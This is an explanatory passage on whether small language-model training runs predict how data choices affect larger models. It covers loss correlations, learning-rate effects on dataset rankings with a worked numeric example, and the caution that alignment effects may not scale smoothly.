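When a large model is too expensive to retrain even once, researchers often train small models and assume that a change in data will affect the large one similarly. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models took 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less, still predicted the large models' results well on four of six tests, but poorly on the other two, which were question-answering tests.

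The small models could predict the effect of data on a task even when they performed poorly on it. On some tests, their accuracy was no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large models. Measuring only accuracy would have hidden this agreement, because a small change in the probability of the right answer can change the loss long before it changes which answer the model picks.

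Datasets as different as Wikipedia and a filtered web collection are fairly easy to rank, but developers usually compare more similar ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained GPT-2 small on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original dataset was better at one common learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates was better at a slightly higher one. Suppose one training step with learning rate η lowers the loss by 3η − 10η² on dataset A and by 2η − 2η² on dataset B. Then A is ahead by 0.20 to 0.18 at η = 0.1, but B is ahead by 0.32 to 0.20 at η = 0.2.

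Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned billion-parameter models above 0.95. The one-step calculation explains why rankings change, but not why the ranking at a low rate should be correct. In the example, A does better at a low rate, but B does better when each dataset is trained at its best rate. Support for the method comes from the experiments and a proof for a simplified type of wide network.

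*DataDecide* (2025) compared eight ways of training at several small sizes and extending the trend to larger models, and found none more efficient than ranking the datasets at a single small size. A single size can't show that one dataset will overtake another in larger models, but such crossovers seem to have been fairly rare in that comparison.

Most of this evidence concerns loss and ordinary benchmarks, which usually change smoothly with model size. Alignment results may not. In the shipping experiments of Baines and colleagues, midtraining changed behaviour only in the larger models. A developer extrapolating such a result should retrain at several sizes and check that the effect keeps the same sign. It should reserve the largest size it can train for testing a prediction made from the smaller ones.
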